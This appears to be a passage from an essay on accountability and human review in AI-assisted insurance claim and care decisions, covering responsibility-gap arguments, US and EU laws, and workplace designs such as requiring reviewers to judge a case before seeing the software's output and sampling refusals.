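Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, for example when the alternative is a long delay, and that some people might prefer it because human officials have treated them unfairly. She asks us to recognise what is lost when we choose it. She also limits her claim to high-stakes decisions, especially where people already have duties to one another. If a customer is missing $20, they just need to receive it, and nobody needs to feel the weight of the matter.

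When an insurer decides on nursing care, a nurse could look at the software's projection, decide whether it fits the patient and tell her the result in person. That would keep much of the software's accuracy and meet Susienka's demand that someone take up the decision. Susienka doubts that giving a person the power to override is enough, because that person is under pressure to agree and is distant from those affected. The nurse would need time to read the file and freedom to disagree, and both cost the insurer money.

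A worker without those things still owes the patient an honest account of what happened and how to challenge the decision, and she should also raise the case with someone who can change it. Once she has done this, her suffering does the patient no further good. Susienka and Williams would probably answer that such feelings matter for more than their results, and someone who cared about the patient might have them anyway, but that doesn't give an employer a reason to rely on them.

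### Responsibility gaps and the managers

If the worker has a good excuse and nobody can blame the software, perhaps nobody is to blame. The dispute over this possibility began in 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that it is unfair to hold the maker or operator of a learning machine responsible for its behaviour. We normally hold an operator responsible because she can predict what the machine will do, but neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can, in principle, predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

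Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which no one can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their actions to one another, as when a case manager can't say why the projection was 17 days. In a public accountability gap, citizens lack an explanation of a public agency's decision. In an active responsibility gap, people who design or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm it may do, as when managers look only at its savings.

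Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that companies and bureaucracies produced a culpability gap before learning machines did, through "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that each has an excuse. AI widens the gap because its workings are opaque and hard to predict. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation.

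They reject Matthias's view as "fatalism". They also reject "deflationism", which treats the responsibility gap as a false problem, and "solutionism", which expects a technical or legal tool to fix it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the dispute partly repeats an older one about how far responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment and guilt.

For insurance, the most convincing reply to Matthias is that managers chose the system and its targets. Suppose an insurer uses software on 10,000 patients a year and knows from testing that its projections are seriously too short for 8% of them. Managers who read the test results can predict about 800 such errors a year, though not which patients they will affect. Matthias is right that nobody could foresee the error in the hip patient's case, but managers could foresee that such errors would occur and could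 have paid someone to look for them. Managers also chose the length-of-stay target that former naviHealth employees described.

Delegating a decision does not remove responsibility for it. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can decide a question himself or pass it to a committee of three that votes by majority. No committee member is responsible for the result, because none of them can guarantee it alone. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because he could have settled the matter either way at the start. A manager who could have set the rules for ending care, but left the question to software and a group of case managers, is in much the same position.

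The reply is weaker when the failure was new. If an update makes a model misread one kind of therapist's note, and careful tests would not have revealed it, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the first few errors. But accountability doesn't depend on blame. The insurer can still explain what happened, restore the patients' care and check other files for the same fault. If it learns of the fault and does none of this, Matthias's excuse no longer applies.

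Managers can have the problem of many hands too. Suppose an insurer can install a system only if its medical, finance and technology directors all approve. Any of them could have blocked it, so all three are responsible for installing it. Suppose they must also all agree before the insurer can remove it. If the finance director refuses, the other two can't remove it alone, and the finance director could not have removed it without their consent. Nobody is then counterfactually responsible for keeping it. But if the chief executive can order its removal without their agreement, she remains responsible for as long as the insurer uses it.

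## Laws and work designs meant to keep a person answerable

Managers choose the software and its targets, but most laws on automated decisions regulate the person who reviews each case. These laws require a person, often a clinician, to make or approve a refusal. The protection this gives depends on what the reviewer must do and whether an outsider can check that she did it.

### Refusals that need a clinician

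California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025. The amended statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1367.01*, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do so, and they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. The software also may not base its output solely on group data. An insurer could argue that a tool like nH Predict, which compares each patient with millions of others, meets this requirement because case managers also enter details about the patient.

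Another paragraph of the statute may do more for accountability, because it requires a plan's letter refusing care to give the treating doctor the name of the professional responsible and a direct telephone number. Karl Sandin, the rehabilitation doctor, often changed the minds of naviHealth's physicians by talking to them. The patient's letter doesn't have to include the number. Plans must also evaluate complaints, look for trends and correct problems, and the regulator can fine them for each failure.

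The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains matching rules for the companies the department supervises, which must open their tools to inspection and periodically review how the tools perform. The guidance doesn't specify how long a clinician must spend on a file or how an inspector could tell whether the clinician had considered it.

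Other states have followed. In April 2026, Digital Health Insights (2026), citing KFF, counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions, and Georgia passed one in May. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) summarises the 2026 laws, including these five.

| State | Effective date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 1 June 2026 | Insurers report their refusals every quarter and say whether software was involved |
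| Indiana | 1 July 2026 | AI can't be the sole basis for cutting a claim's billing code unless a health professional reviews the medical record |
| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | Insurers certify each year that their AI does not rely on group data or discriminate, and that they check its accuracy |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | AI may take part in decisions, but a licensed provider must review and approve refusals |
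| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Insurers disclose their use of AI, and clinicians refuse care only on their own independent judgement |

Washington, which also passed a law in 2026, bars insurers from relying "solely" on AI to refuse care, so an insurer could comply with very little human involvement. Arizona's HB 2175 is stricter. According to Mondaq (2026), it requires medical directors to review each refusal individually and forbids them to rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". That wording covers a colleague's advice as well as a computer's, so it would also apply to a committee that refused care after a 30-second discussion.

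These laws mostly cover decisions about medical necessity. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that they don't necessarily cover administrative refusals, such as a finding that the plan excludes the treatment. The laws would not help the homeowner with the ruined kitchen floor. For home and car insurance, at least 25 states have issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the insurance commissioners' association. The bulletin tells insurers to have policies and controls for AI and to answer regulators' questions about it.

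Most workers with health cover from an employer belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and the federal law on employee benefits, ERISA, would probably override state AI rules for those plans. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when a plan uses AI. The department did not need a law about AI to sue a large claims administrator for refusing claims in bulk without assessing each one, and the case ended in a settlement fund for the patients.

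### The Medicare rule and the WISeR pilot

The federal rule for Medicare Advantage was issued in 2023 and applied to plans from 2024. It requires a suitable professional to review refusals and bars insurers from relying on an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. Later guidance added that an algorithm can't be the sole basis for a refusal. Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, points out that the government didn't define the review or a way of checking it. He thinks even reviews of 1.2 seconds per claim, which journalists reported at Cigna, might technically meet the standard.

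In January 2026 the federal agency that runs Medicare began the six-year WISeR pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It brings prior authorisation to some services in traditional Medicare, which had seldom required it. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for items the agency considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. The agency says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay.

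The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued in March 2026 for records about the pilot, but not to stop it. It says the companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from refused care, so a company would gain each time its reviewers turned down a request. It also alleges that approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92% found in Medicare Advantage. A low rate doesn't show that the refusals are wrong, because the agency chose services it already suspected of overuse. Reviewing a sample of the refused files would give better evidence.

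### Federal attempts to limit state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. KFF reports that his administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while letting states enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws. A state rule about who may deny medical care could be treated as either kind of law.

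The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but accepts that the threat of federal lawsuits puts pressure on states. The order also called for reports from two federal agencies by 11 March 2026. Mondaq's *The State Of AI Regulation In Healthcare* (2026) found in August that they had not appeared. Meanwhile, states kept passing laws.

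### European rules

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to insurance of every kind. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate these decisions when a contract requires it, when the person explicitly consents or when a law allows it. In the first two cases, the customer can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

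The word "solely" creates the same difficulty as in Washington's law, but the EU's Court of Justice reduced it in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A German lender had refused a customer a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency said it had only supplied a number, and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An outside vendor whose claims scores an insurer nearly always follows might be in SCHUFA's position, even if an adjuster signs the letters. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning extends to software that an insurer runs itself.

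In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also found human review inadequate in Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud, because the employees' part in them was little more than symbolic. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated result, and that giving them the formula is not enough.

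Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

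EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so Article 14 doesn't yet bind insurers. When it does, it will apply to pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not to claims handling, which isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Awareness of automation bias also does little to help an adjuster who has no time to read the file.

### A right to reach a human agent

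California has also passed a customer service law, which the governor signed on 28 September (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026) and which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Holland & Knight, *Keeping Humans In The Loop*, 2026). Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not pass off a chatbot as a human. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, they must make a good-faith effort to connect one within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. After that, hold times should not exceed 15 minutes at a stretch or an hour in total.

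Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law. The exemptions include hospitals' health care communications and credit reporting agencies, but do not list insurers.

A district council of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members have jobs at stake, sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026). Business groups opposed it, and CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) predicted large compliance costs, worse service and higher prices. The groups wrote in June, before the final amendments.

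The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support, but it doesn't require that person to be able to change anything. If the customer with the broken lamp reached an agent in four minutes and learned that the system blocks refunds after 30 days, she would have received everything the law requires. The agent could still understand an unusual problem and tell her how to complain. To give her more, a law would have to guarantee access to someone with the power to correct the decision.

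### Green's criticism of human oversight

An influential criticism of such rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy. Green examined 41 policies that restricted decisions made solely by a machine, stressed the official's discretion or called for "meaningful" human input. He concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies ask, because they fail to judge when an algorithm is wrong and their overrides often make decisions worse.

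Green thinks such policies can be harmful as well as ineffective. A promise that a person will check the result makes it easier to adopt a faulty system, and vendors and agencies can then blame that person when the system goes wrong. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

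Defenders can answer that poor performance partly reflects poor conditions, so a law could require better ones. Schwarcz explains that this is hard because meaningful review happens in the reviewer's mind, and a regulator can observe only substitutes for it. Reviewers can let a required minimum time pass without thinking about the case, and they may not read the full file even if the law requires that they have access to it. A low override rate could mean an accurate system or a reviewer who never disagrees, and generative AI can write the notes that are supposed to prove somebody thought about the case.

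California's statute requires a reviewer to examine the recommendation, the history and the circumstances, so his claim that no state specifies this is slightly overstated. But he is right that no state specifies how to check whether the reviewer did so.

Even imperfect review makes refusals slower and more expensive. Cigna reportedly refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months. Its doctors would have needed 100 hours to review them at 1.2 seconds each, but 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or about 72 doctors working full time for the two months. If a doctor's hour cost $150, each review would cost $12.50 instead of five cents. The added expense would give an insurer a reason to drop refusals that were hardly worth defending, though it might also raise its premiums.

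Green's proposal and the review laws are compatible. A regulator could allow automated recommendations only if the insurer showed that its reviewers caught a reasonable share of the wrong ones. The California statute requires plans to review the tool's performance but does not require them to test the people who check its output.

### Lack of review as bad faith

Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, proposes relying on courts through the law of first-party bad faith, which lets policyholders claim extra damages when their own insurer treats them unreasonably. The doctrine exists because insurers could otherwise profit by refusing valid claims. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 kitchen-floor claims of $4,800 each, and ten of the policyholders sue and win. If the insurer has to pay only what it owed those ten, it pays $48,000 and keeps $432,000, minus its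 legal costs.

When an insurer refuses a claim, courts in most US states mainly consider whether the refusal was wrong and whether the insurer knew or should have known that. They may also consider how the insurer investigated the claim, but only a handful of states let a policyholder sue over the process alone, without showing that the refusal was wrong.

Schwarcz argues that an automated refusal can harm someone even when it is correct. He draws on procedural justice research, which finds that people care about being treated fairly whether or not they win. A claimant who uploads documents for software to read has had no chance to be heard by a person, and the refusal implies that her loss did not merit a person's attention. It also comes soon after the loss, when she is depending on the insurer's promise.

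He therefore wants courts to treat heavily automated refusals without meaningful human oversight as strong evidence of procedural bad faith. A state could let policyholders sue on that ground without proving the refusal wrong. A more cautious state could treat the missing review as initial evidence that the insurer was reckless, which the insurer could then rebut.

One objection Schwarcz considers is that customers could choose insurers that review claims properly, but he replies that customers learn almost nothing about claims handling before they buy. Cost and accuracy are harder problems, and he accepts that the doctrine would probably raise premiums and that human review sometimes makes AI's answers worse. He suggests letting software approve claims quickly and using people only for refusals and reductions. The insurer Lemonade reported that it had fully automated about 55% of its claim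 approvals by the end of 2025.

The doctrine would also make group lawsuits easier. Everyone whose claim went through the same system could raise the same question of whether reviewers had time to read the files, whereas the reasonableness of a refusal depends on each policyholder's facts. Schwarcz expects this to put more pressure on insurers, and he concedes that some might settle even when their review was genuine. He thinks judges can at least recognise the extreme cases, in which reviewers lack the time, information, authority or incentive to disagree, and the Amsterdam ruling on Uber gives this view some support.

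The injury itself needs better evidence. The research he cites comes mainly from courts, police encounters, workplaces and similar settings. He also mentions a study in which messages written by AI made people feel heard, though less so when they knew AI had written them. Insurance customers may mind a quick automated answer less than litigants would, though they may mind it more when the answer is no.

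ERISA blocks state bad-faith claims against most employer health plans, so his proposal would apply mainly to home and car insurance, individual health policies, and life and disability cover bought outside work. The clearest reports of automated refusals come from health insurance, but the proposal would cover only part of that market.

### An adjuster who cannot explain the tool

American lawyers already question adjusters about software. Expert witness Rami Hashish reports in Claims Journal that requests for evidence now ask about AI tools, and that many adjusters could not name the models they use. He says adjusters have to defend reasoning they did not produce. He sells analysis in this field, so he has an interest in alarming insurers. The law firm McGuireWoods advises policyholders to seek evidence about AI when they sue over a denied claim. It argues that an insurer that can't explain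 a decision may be unable to show that it investigated the claim reasonably, as most states' laws require.

Suppose the adjuster in the kitchen-floor case has to testify. The homeowner's lawyer asks how the software arrived at $3,900. She doesn't know, and may reasonably say that she isn't an engineer. The lawyer then asks about her own part in the decision. She answers that she read the plumber's invoice, that she had 60 files that morning, and that she would have needed a written reason and the examiner's consent to pay.

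Under present law in most states, those answers would help the homeowner mainly if the refusal was wrong, as it was here. If courts adopted Schwarcz's proposal, the answers could count against the insurer even if the refusal was right. The limits on the worker's freedom to decide, which a customer may now hear as an excuse, would become part of the insurer's misconduct.

The proposal could also put her under more pressure. An insurer accused of automating refusals would want to prove that a person decided, and it would point to her. Its lawyers might stress that she could have overridden the system and chose not to. A record of her workload and of how the company treated earlier overrides would protect her better than a training certificate. It would also help if her file showed what she had checked, since she can explain that without understanding the model.

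### Judging the case before seeing the output

Employers can also have reviewers record their own view before the software shows its answer. Krügel and colleagues recommended this order, and two experiments have tested versions of it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some saw it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

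In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a smaller study of professionals, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read animals' X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down.

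Writing down a view can make people attached to it, which leads to worse decisions when the system is more accurate. An insurer that asks workers to do this would need a second rule for disagreements, such as sending the file to a colleague who sees both answers without knowing which came from the software.

The insurer could also use the first answers to measure deference, by counting how often a reviewer changed a correct answer to match a wrong recommendation. It can't tell this from the finished file. The main drawback is the reading time. If the insurer applied the rule only to planned refusals, and 200 of every 1,000 claims were refusals that each took five minutes to read, reviewers would spend about 17 hours reading per 1,000 claims. Neither experiment involved claims workers or call-centre agents.

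### Having to justify the decision

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested another remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Participants did a simulated task with an automated aid, and the researchers held some of them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of omission and commission and checked the aid against other evidence more often.

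Making pilots accountable had no overall effect in the earlier cockpit study, but those who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. That comparison can't establish cause, because careful pilots may feel more accountable. The results do suggest that telling professionals to justify themselves adds little when they already expect to.

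The effect of having to explain a decision also depends on the audience. Lerner and Tetlock's review of experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people thought more carefully when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and how they decided, and whose opinion they did not know. When people knew what the audience wanted to hear, they tended to move towards it. An adjuster who answers to a manager with a target for refusals may therefore lean towards refusing claims.

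Many claims systems ask for reasons only when a worker overrides the recommendation. This makes overriding more work, which raises *c* in the earlier model, but adds no work to agreeing. An insurer could ask for two sentences of explanation whether the worker agrees or overrides, or only when the worker sends a refusal. In the kitchen-floor case, the adjuster would have had to explain in writing why the plumber's invoice did not change the result, and she might have realized that she couldn't.

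If staff had to write a reason for each automated refusal they accept, 200 refusals a day would take ten hours of staff time at three minutes each. The insurer would also have to stop the language model that drafts the letters from drafting the reasons. No trial has tested this requirement on adjusters, and a call-centre agent with a six-minute target would have little time to write reasons.

### Protection for workers who override

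In September 2026, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected health care workers who disagreed with clinical software. The bill, the California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), would have required employers to tell staff that they could override the software's output when their judgement or the standard of care required it, and would have banned retaliation. In Capitol Weekly, a supporter said that workers get the blame if they follow a wrong recommendation but risk punishment if they override it. An opponent feared that the bill would shield a clinician whose override harmed a patient.

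CalMatters (2026) reports that the bill would also have stopped companies that made, chose or used the software from escaping liability by arguing that a worker failed to override it. That defence could hurt the adjuster in the witness box. Governor Newsom objected to other parts of the bill. He thought the test for retaliation was impractical and that the labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards.

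He did sign SB 947, which applies from July 2027. Employers will not be able to discipline or dismiss anyone on a software output alone. A person must corroborate it with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. This could help a call-centre agent whose automated score fell because she spent 20 minutes on a refund. But the law guards against careless measurement, so a manager could still corroborate the score by noting that the call did take 20 minutes, even if the target was bad.

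A company could set its own rules to protect insurance staff. For example, it could leave any extension that a second clinician supports out of a case manager's length-of-stay figures, and punish only overrides made without reading the file or for personal gain. In the model, this would lower both *c* and *d*. The company would make some mistaken payments as a result. Researchers have not compared claims offices with and without such protection, so nobody knows how many more wrong refusals staff would correct.

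### Testing the reviewers and sampling the refusals

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a reviewer overrides 2% of a system's refusals, the system may be making few errors and she may be catching nearly all of them, or it may be making many and she may be missing most.

An insurer could learn more by slipping test files with known errors into the reviewer's queue. Suppose it adds 50 wrongful refusals and she catches ten. If she also catches 20% of real errors, and her overrides are correct, then the 2% of refusals she overrides are a fifth of the system's errors, and about 10% of its refusals are wrong. With only 50 test files, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The insurer would have to remove the test files before sending any letters.

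Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. This might also help people who check software that is nearly always right, because its errors are rare and people tend to miss rare targets. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. But reading a claim file is not the same as searching an image, and the idea remains untested in insurance.

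Sampling refusals, including those nobody appealed, has a better record because the US inspector general has already used it. If an insurer checked 400 refusals and found 13% wrong, as the inspector general did, it would know the true rate to within about three percentage points. At half an hour per file, the check would take 200 hours and cost $20,000 at $100 an hour. The reviewers should not see the original decision, because they would be likely to defer to it too.

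The 400 checks would uncover about 52 wrongful refusals, and the insurer could then reopen every other file with the same faults. Regulators could require this. Maryland will receive quarterly counts of refusals, and its commissioner can investigate a sharp rise, but the counts won't show which refusals were wrong.

Most of these designs concern the worker and the software. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the operator, when the person affected also needs to be able to understand and question the decision. An insurer could help with this by printing the responsible reviewer's name and direct number on the patient's letter as well as the doctor's. Some reviewers would receive abusive calls, and many would spend part of the day on the phone, but they would also hear about errors that nobody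 had appealed.
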